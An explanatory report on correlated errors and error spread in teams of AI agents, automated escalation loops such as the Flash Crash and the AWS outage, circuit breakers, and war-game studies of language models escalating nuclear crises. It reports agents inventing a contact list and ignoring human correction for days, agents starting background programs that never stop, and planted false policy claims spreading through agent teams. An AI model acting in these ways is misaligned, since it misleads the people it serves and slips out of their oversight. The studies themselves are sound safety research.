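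Several studies have measured how often models fail together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two of the models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. Errors by agents running on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always erred together. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of size N with correlation ρ is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which gives 1.4 for ten agents with a correlation of 0.68. The ten agents together were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone (70.2%).

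Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In the same study, the correlation between different models was about 0.40, which makes ten agents worth 2.2 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would arise even among unrelated forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Still, a utility that buys its checking agent from a second vendor shouldn't assume the check is independent.

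### When agents pass errors to each other

Many systems divide a job among several agents, which can correct or spread one another's mistakes. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team, each with the same computing budget.

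| Structure | How it works | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and software joins their results | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs agents that also talk to one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 4.4 |

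Kim and colleagues explain that the 17 in the last column is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' output. It doesn't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as single agents. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows with a short proof why the larger figure can't be a ratio of failure rates. If each of n agents gets its part of a job wrong with probability p, the chance that at least one part is wrong is at most n × p. A team of four therefore can't fail more than four times as often as one of its members. Kim and colleagues' main experiments used up to four agents, so a ratio of 17.2 would be impossible.

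The amount of amplification also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams. Whether the job suited a team mattered more. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study different sources in parallel. Independent teams did 70% worse at a planning task in which each step depended on the last.

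*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a particular error spreads, which these averages don't. The researchers planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the instructions of a team's first agent. They tried this in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five, every agent ended up repeating the notice or relying on it, including in teams that had a reviewer.

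Xie and colleagues model the spread of an error like that of an infection. An agent that has adopted an error passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and an agent drops the error with probability δ in each round. If every agent reads the messages of k others, an error that few agents hold spreads when β × k is greater than δ. For teams in which everyone reads everything, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. In such a team of five, k is 4 and β × k is 1.48, nearly 60 times the rate at which agents drop the error. Cutting the number of agents that read each message would slow the spread, but the error would still grow even if k were 1, so the team also needs a way to make agents drop false claims.

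How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a coordinating agent, an error planted in the coordinator reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 16% of the team in one framework and 10% in the other. A coordinator that checks everyone's work can therefore stop other agents' mistakes and still spread its own further than any worker would.

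Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar difference with questions that required facts from several documents. An error in the material that all the agents read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while the same error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The teams evidently coped with most isolated errors, whereas Xie and colleagues saw near-total spread. Differences in method may explain this. Xie and colleagues put their notice in an agent's standing instructions, which models tend to treat as authoritative, and counted how many agents adopted it, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers.

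Another experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this explanation. A false claim inserted into an ordinary message usually spoiled the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, but when they presented the claim as company policy, it did so in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The experiment simulated an attack, but an honest mistake in an official document looks just as authoritative. At the utility, a wrong pressure limit in the shared manual would be more dangerous than a wrong guess by one agent.

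Time also makes an error harder to remove. Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment where AI agents from several companies were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. While looking for the list, another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The error spread even though the agents ran on different models.

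One remedy is to record where each claim came from. Xie and colleagues built software that splits agents' messages into separate claims, compares each with a record of confirmed facts, and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. The software kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. In the AI Village, a label showing that Claude Sonnet had created the file without any data might have ended the search on the first day.

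### Least privilege, delayed deletion and separate backups

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and argued that it mainly limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also recommended two keys for sensitive actions, so that no single accident or breach of trust is enough to carry one out. AWS's new rule on peer review applies the same idea.

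At the utility, an agent's key should cover only the pumping stations it works on and the actions it needs there. An agent that only needs to change pump speeds shouldn't be able to erase the controller's program. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent giving work to another agent pass on narrower permissions than its own.

Least privilege can't prevent mistakes within the task. An agent whose job is to delete old records needs permission to delete records, and it may choose the wrong ones. With delayed deletion, the system hides the records at once but keeps them for a set period, during which anyone with the right permission can restore them. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so Railway's 48 hours would be too short for a file that staff open once a month. Delayed deletion also can't undo actions that have already affected the outside world, such as sending a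 payment or bursting a water main.

Backups cover longer periods, provided that the same error can't destroy them. They need to be stored elsewhere, under a credential the agent doesn't have, and to go back far enough. If the utility keeps each daily backup for 30 days and finds the overwritten meter readings after 45, every copy it still has contains the error. McLaughlin reports in *Rubrik Tests 'Undo Button' for Malfunctioning AI Agents* that backup software companies have begun adapting their tools to reverse agents' changes.

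These measures are much older than AI agents, yet organisations still grant too much access. Sometimes the broad option is the easiest to choose, as it was when PocketOS created its token. Sometimes the agent inherits the permissions of the person using it, as Kiro reportedly did. It can also be hard to list in advance what access an agent will need, because people use agents for jobs whose steps they haven't worked out.

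People also notice overly narrow permissions sooner, because the agent stops working and someone complains the same day, whereas overly broad permissions cause no visible trouble until there is an accident. Suppose narrow permissions cause two refusals a week at the utility, and each takes 15 minutes to sort out. That adds up to 26 hours of staff time a year. If broad permissions add a 1% yearly chance of an accident that takes 2,000 hours to repair, the expected repair time is 20 hours a year, and the utility saves time by granting broad permissions. If the chance is 5%, the expected repair time is 100 hours a year, and narrow permissions save time.

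A manager sees the refusals every week but can only guess at the chance of an accident. The 2,000-hour figure may also leave out people who had no say in the decision. In the PocketOS incident, car-rental firms that had never heard of the token did much of the emergency work.

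## How do automated systems drive each other to extremes?

In an escalation loop, two automated systems push each other to extremes because each responds to the other's last move with a stronger one. Both systems may work exactly as their owners intended and still produce a result that neither owner wanted.

Two booksellers on Amazon got into such a loop in April 2011. Michael Eisen's biology lab needed a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. According to *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011), used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices and worked out the sellers' rules, which Adweek quotes. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

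Each seller's pricing rule had a plausible purpose. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen presumed that bordeebook didn't have the book and had to charge more than the going price to cover buying a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it.

### When does a loop grow?

Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price rose about 27% a day. If it had started at $35, it would have passed $23 million in the 57th round.

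| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $35 |
| 10 | $377 |
| 20 | About $4,100 |
| 30 | About $44,000 |
| 40 | About $473,000 |
| 50 | $5.1 million |
| 57 | $26.9 million |

The real prices fit this formula closely. Applying it to the $1,730,045.91 that Eisen's lab saw, for ten more rounds and one last increase by bordeebook, gives a figure within $50 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93.

More generally, a loop grows when the two agents' responses multiply to more than one. Suppose the hypothetical utility's agent pumps an extra 1.2 litres a second for every extra litre its neighbour pumps, and the neighbour's agent pumps an extra 0.9 litres for every extra litre in return. The product is 1.08, so each round's increase is 8% larger than the last and doubles about every nine rounds. Changing one of the two agents is enough to stop this growth. If the neighbour's agent responded with only 0.5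 litres, the product would be 0.6 and the loop would die out. An initial increase of 10 litres a second would still add up to 25 at the first utility (10 + 6 + 3.6 and so on), but no further.

A loop like this grows until it reaches a physical limit or someone intervenes. At the peak, someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* points out that neither program had a sanity check. If either seller had required a person to approve any price above $500, the loop would have stopped by about the twelfth round. Both sellers used simple formulas, with no AI in today's sense.

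### Loops, cascades and simultaneous moves

Automated systems can also fail together without responding to each other. In a one-way cascade, a failure spreads to the systems that depend on the failed one, but their failures don't make the original one worse. In a simultaneous move, many systems react in the same way to the same event.

| Pattern | Example at the utility | What would help |
|---|---|---|
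| Escalation loop | Two agents each pump harder because the other did | Weaken or cap one agent's response |
| One-way cascade | A power cut stops a pump, a tank runs dry and a hospital loses its water | Add a larger tank or a backup generator |
| Simultaneous move | Fifty pumps with identical settings switch off during the same voltage dip | Vary the settings or stagger the response |

Each pattern needs its own remedy. Capping how strongly two agents respond to each other does not help when fifty pumps are all responding to the power supply. Incidents often combine the patterns, so investigators have to work out which one caused most of the damage.

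### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The main official account is a joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

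The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded about 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200, according to the official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

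This rapid trading could create a loop because the selling program treated all trading volume alike. For every 100 contracts that the fast traders passed among themselves, the program would try to sell nine more. The loop would grow if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9% of 11 is about one. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume did make the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

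By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had an automatic safeguard to stop trades that would move the price too far because too few orders were waiting, and it then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. In its response to the official report, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The exchange was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its explanation.

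The selling program kept running until 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes when prices were falling, then the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes while prices were rising. The size of the sale can't explain the crash by itself, because the market absorbed even faster selling once enough buyers had returned.

The pause did not protect individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The fall did not trigger any of the existing US circuit breakers for the whole stock market, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

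Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell. The short-term traders they studied, including slower market makers, together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Kyle concludes that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused or prevented the crash, although their selling made the fall worse. These findings are compatible with a loop, because programs that respond to each other can make a crash worse without changing their behaviour.

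The role of the large seller is also in dispute. Its program accounted for fewer than half of the roughly 80,000 net contracts that long-term investors sold during the fall. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the fund manager Waddell & Reed denied its trades were disruptive. In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to this practice, which is legally known as spoofing. Some deliberate manipulation may have been involved in the crash, but the programs that reacted to each other were not meant to manipulate the market.

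None of the accounts attributes the Flash Crash to AI in today's sense. The selling program followed a fixed rule, and the fast traders' software was more complex but predated language-model agents. The programs seem to have done what their owners told them to do, whereas Knight Capital's loss two years later came from faulty code at one firm.

### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia has long used bots, programs that carry out routine edits such as fixing links. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often bots reversed one another's edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, each bot reversed other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the decade, while each human editor reversed other humans' edits an average of three times. Some pairs of bots reversed each other's edits for years.

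Much of this apparent fighting was routine maintenance. For *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker read the explanations that bots leave with their edits and looked at individual cases. When an administrator locks a page, for example, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock ends. The second edit reverses the first, but the bots are cooperating. Geiger and Halfaker identified only about 1.4% of the reversals between bots on English Wikipedia as real conflicts. Their conclusion is more convincing than the raw count of reversals because they checked what the edits were for.

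Some bots did get stuck in real loops. In July 2016, one bot was supposed to add archived copies to footnotes with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the footnote. Another bot repaired the footnote, and the first one damaged it again. They reversed each other's edits 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on a single page in four days. The faulty bot kept labeling its edits as "rescuing" sources, so anyone who read only its log would have thought it was working properly.

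Another loop began when an administrator renamed a category of video games and told one bot to move the articles. The administrator forgot to update the page that a second bot relied on, so that bot moved them back. Both bots were following their instructions, but the instructions conflicted.

The product of the responses in these loops was one, because each edit cancelled the last without making a larger change. The loops therefore didn't grow, though they wasted effort and could leave an article wrong. The bots followed fixed rules and did not use AI in today's sense. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe that the conflicts they measured ended in 2013, when Wikipedia moved most links between languages to a central database. Other kinds of loop could still occur, as the 2016 case shows.

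### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many of its services for more than 14 hours. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program regularly writes a new plan for these addresses, and three independent copies of another program put the plans into effect. Two of those copies, called A and B here, interfered with each other:

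1. Copy A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Copy B picked up a much newer plan and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Copy A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. Copy B began its usual clean-up, which deletes very old plans, and deleted copy A's plan even though it was now in use.
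5. This removed every numerical address for DynamoDB's main entry and left the system in a state that no copy could repair.

AWS's engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the outage began. The two copies undid each other's work, but they collided only once, so this was not an escalation loop. The cause was an out-of-date check, the same weakness the hypothetical support agent had because it checked its permissions only at start-up.

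Most of the outage came after DynamoDB recovered. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a lease, a kind of temporary registration, with each one. It needs DynamoDB to do this, so many leases had expired by then. The system tried to renew so many at once that requests timed out before it finished them. It then put those requests back in the queue, so the queue stayed too long to process in time.

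Such a system can't recover by itself once its queue grows too long. Suppose a hypothetical system can process 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 300 in three minutes. With 3,000 requests waiting, it needs 30 minutes to reach the last one, so most requests expire and rejoin the queue before their turn. The system stays busy but makes little progress. AWS's engineers ended the real loop by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines, which emptied their queues.

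Another loop affected the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed automatic health checks. The system removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its results, so it removed more equipment, some of it healthy. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and stopped the automatic removals at 9:36, which brought all the healthy equipment back into service.

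AWS does not mention AI in its account of the outage. The outage combined a collision, a cascade through services that needed DynamoDB, and at least two loops that slowed recovery. Fixing the original fault was not enough, because the loops could continue without it.

### When 1,500 megawatts of data centres disconnected

On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the power grid at almost the same time. Data centres need a steady voltage, so their protective equipment switches them to batteries or generators when the grid's voltage drops. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the disconnection to a failed lightning arrester on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds,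 and the grid's protection worked correctly every time.

Some data centres had controls that counted these voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, the controls typically moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts disconnected. Nobody had designed the line equipment and the data centre controls to work together, though neither malfunctioned.

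The data centres acted at the same time mainly because they were responding to the same dips, not to one another. Power stations were suddenly producing more than customers were using, so the grid's frequency and voltage rose. NERC found no serious effect on reliability, although operators had to bring the voltage down.

A larger disconnection on 22 July 2026 did spread from one group of data centres to another. According to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, a line fault caused 2,970 megawatts of data centres to switch to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused a second group of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts and says it brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

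The second group was 37% of the size of the first, and no third group followed. The reaction died out, as it does in any loop where each round is smaller than the one before. If more data centres were close to their voltage limits, the second group could be larger than the first, and the reaction could grow.

Many data centres run AI, but conventional protective equipment triggered the disconnection. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine by an engineer who designs power systems for AWS, argues that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied designs from site to site, so the sites reacted in the same way. The same could happen with AI agents if hundreds of utilities bought one vendor's pump agent and kept its default settings.

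### What happens when language models interact?

A bookseller could have predicted the danger by multiplying two numbers. Such problems are much harder to predict with language models, because a model's response depends on the wording of the conversation and can change from one round to the next. Developers therefore need to run agents together to find out what they do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that developers usually test AI systems separately, even though the systems will soon interact. They list several ways that agents adapting to each other can become unstable, including feedback loops, repeating cycles and sudden shifts. They also note that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, so there was little evidence from real use.

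Some experiments have produced loops in conversation. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a particular task, they turned to the nature of consciousness in at least 90% of conversations, according to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, a report on the model's testing. They often went on to exchange effusive thanks and spiritual language. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. One plausible explanation is that each copy matched the other's tone and went slightly further, as the booksellers' programs did with prices.

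The same thing can happen when agents do have a job. In the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which AI agents ran small shops, Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent an AI manager. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Neither agent had a reason to end the conversation, since each message called for a reply.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that wasted computing resources. The researchers gave agents email, chat accounts and control of their own computers, then invited twenty colleagues to interact with them over two weeks. One person got two agents to relay messages to each other, which they did for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The waste was minor, but nothing in the setup would have stopped a more expensive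 exchange. The agents also started background programs that had no instruction to stop.

Agents can also settle on the same behaviour by copying one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Whole populations agreed on one name, although each agent could see only its own past interactions. Groups sometimes came to strongly prefer a name that individual agents did not favour at the start. A small group of agents that always chose a different name could then change everyone's choice.

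It is less clear that language models would cause market bubbles. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had them trade in a simulated market that often produces bubbles and crashes among human participants. The models mostly kept the price close to the asset's real value, so bubbles were weaker. Their strategies also varied less than people's. This suggests that models may be less likely than people to chase a rising price, but more likely to all make the same mistake. The correlated errors in the forecasting studies are further evidence that models share mistakes.

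Apart from war games, most of these experiments involve low stakes and no physical equipment. They show that current agents can fall into loops and copy one another, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a power grid or a stock market. Error chains in teams of agents also differ from escalation, because a false claim can spread through a team without any agent responding more strongly to it.

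### Circuit breakers and China's four-day experiment

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity that crosses a limit. After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to add pauses for individual shares, because the pause in E-mini trading had not protected them. Market-wide circuit breakers now pause all US stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, and close the market for the day after 20%. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

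China introduced a similar system in January 2016 and withdrew it after four trading days. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell past both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. That evening the regulator suspended the system, saying it had done more harm than good.

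The regulator blamed a "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before they lose the chance, which pushes prices towards the limit. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how this can happen. In the model, prices become more volatile as they approach the limit, and they are more likely to reach it than they would be without a halt.

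China's limits were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two limits in the United States. Chinese investors who still wanted to sell after the 15-minute halt had good reason to do so immediately, before a further fall closed the market. The circuit breaker had created a new loop in which falling prices caused sales, which pushed prices down further.

The halts were probably not the main reason for the slump, because Chinese shares fell further later that month without them. The comparison with the Flash Crash suggests that a pause helps when programs are reacting to each other faster than buyers can return. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because it gave those buyers time. In China, many investors had reasons to sell that a 15-minute break did not remove.

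Pausing trading in one part of a connected market can also disrupt other parts. On 24 August 2015, the newer US rules for pausing individual securities halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to price funds that held paused shares.

### Rate limits and deliberate delay

A rate limit restricts how often a system can act. It slows a growing loop but doesn't stop it, because the product of the responses stays the same. The booksellers ran one round a day and would have needed eight weeks to get from $35 to $23 million, while programs running one round a second would have needed less than a minute.

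The extra time helps only if someone is watching. From April 2010 to October 2012, two other Wikipedia bots kept reversing each other's changes to how links were written. One of them made its corrections only every month or two, and more than two years passed before anyone noticed. People soon complained about the much faster conflict over footnotes in 2016. A rate limit therefore works better with an alarm for repeated reversals, such as one that alerts staff when an agent changes the same setting back for the third time.

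Limiting the size of each response can stop the escalation. After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove when health checks failed. It also planned to slow the flow of new work as queues grew, which would address the congestion that delayed its recovery. The hypothetical utilities could similarly cap how much extra water each agent may pump in response to its neighbour.

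Waiting before reacting is a good way to handle brief disturbances. In November 2026, PJM (2026) proposed that large data centres stay connected through specified dips and rises in voltage and frequency, a requirement called ride-through. The rule would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC also submitted a proposal to the federal energy regulator that month. According to the commentary in POWER Magazine, some existing sites can't ride through these disturbances without a redesign that would take years.

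Reconnection also needs a delay, because if 1,500 megawatts of data centres all came back at once, demand would jump as suddenly as it had fallen. NERC therefore recommends that grid operators agree in advance on how quickly large sites may reconnect.

Delays in the information an agent receives make loops worse. If the pump agent receives tank levels an hour late, it may keep pumping for an hour after the tank is full, then stay off too long once the high reading arrives. An agent should wait before reacting to a brief change, but it needs current measurements when it does react.

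Any automatic halt must also leave the system in a safe state. Five seconds without trading did little harm in 2010, but a circuit breaker that switched off both utilities' pumps would leave people without water once the tanks ran dry. A better breaker would hold each pump at a moderate speed that engineers had chosen beforehand, which would stop the agents from reacting to each other and keep the water flowing.

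## Could AI systems escalate a conflict before people can stop it?

If opposing forces let software return fire, a clash could grow faster than any commander could follow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes of automated markets.

Suppose a northern and a southern navy patrol the same strait. A northern drone loses its navigation signal and drifts towards a southern ship, whose software mistakes it for an attacker and shoots it down. Northern software detects the shot and fires at the ship's radar. The ship is now under real attack, so its software fires at the launcher. All this might take less than a minute, while both admirals are still reading the first alert.

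### What the argument assumes

The story assumes that software on both sides may fire without a person's approval, that it can't reliably tell an accident from an attack, and that each side expects to lose if it waits. If any one of these assumptions were false, the exchange would probably stop. An officer who had to approve each shot might telephone the other navy first. Software that recognised a lost drone would not shoot at it. A captain whose ship could survive the first hit could wait before firing.

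The fear of losing by waiting is the hardest to remove, and it also pushes governments to give software the authority to fire. If the northern navy does this, the southern navy has more reason to do the same. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Scharre describes this as pressure to "go faster to keep up".

Such an escalation loop would be harder to stop than a market crash. In 2010 the Chicago exchange could pause trading for everyone at once. Nobody has that power over two navies, and whichever stopped firing first would risk being hit next.

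### When defence software looks like an attacker

The same thing could happen between computer networks. Suppose one country's defence software detects an intrusion from a server abroad and disables the server, which belongs to a foreign ministry but had been hijacked by criminals. The second country's defence software treats this as an unprovoked attack and disables the machines it came from, which prompts another response. If each response takes two seconds and hits 1.5 times as many computers as the last, an exchange that starts with ten computers will be hitting about 33,000 at a time after 40 seconds.

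Nobody has died at this point, but if one of those computers runs an air-defence radar, officers may take its failure as the start of an air raid.

Software that only blocks traffic on its own network can't start this loop, because nothing it does reaches the other country. The danger comes from allowing software to strike back at outside machines. A government could leave that decision to people, but this would let an attack continue while they decide.

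### What happened when people played with autonomous weapons

Nobody has observed a flash war, so the evidence comes from war games, in which players act out an invented crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes a game in which people commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, where a deliberate action provokes a stronger reaction than expected. The paper also concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. One exploratory game makes this kind of escalation plausible but can't show how likely it is.

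Some players raised or lowered their systems' autonomy to show how determined they were. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Using greater autonomy as a signal is risky, though, because it also removes the person who could call off the threat.

### Language models as national leaders

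In more recent studies, language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The study tested five models in three scenarios (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

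No model significantly de-escalated in any scenario, and all tended to build up their armed forces. In some runs, escalation rose by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers could not predict when. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear action in about 0.2% of their moves, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training, chose it in about 7%.

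All five models are long out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 still suggests that training can restrain a model and that removing the training could remove the restraint.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and 214 national security experts responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Halfway through, a new American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six, with 80 games for each set-up.

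GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list.

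By contrast, in another game set in the Taiwan Strait, the human players were consistently more aggressive than the AI, according to the National Security Institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report on Findings* (2024). Whether models escalate more than people evidently depends on the game, the model and the people.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne used newer models and a harsher setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, over 329 turns in total, as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but didn't have to follow through.

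| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for an enemy's homeland. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, which became the headline result. But that figure counts every action at or above that level, and some of the higher ones are only threats, such as a "Final Nuclear Warning", so the share of games in which someone fired a nuclear weapon may be lower.

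The models' lack of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the options ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it typically escalated beyond a strategic nuclear threat and won 75% of the time. A test without a deadline would have made the model look much safer than it was. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

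The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with such an accident. In one, it had ordered several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and no other model did.

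If each action has a 10% chance of an accident, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Payne chose the accident rates for the game, so this isn't an estimate for real forces. But a real opponent would also see only the strike and have to guess whether it was intentional.

### A larger test in August 2026

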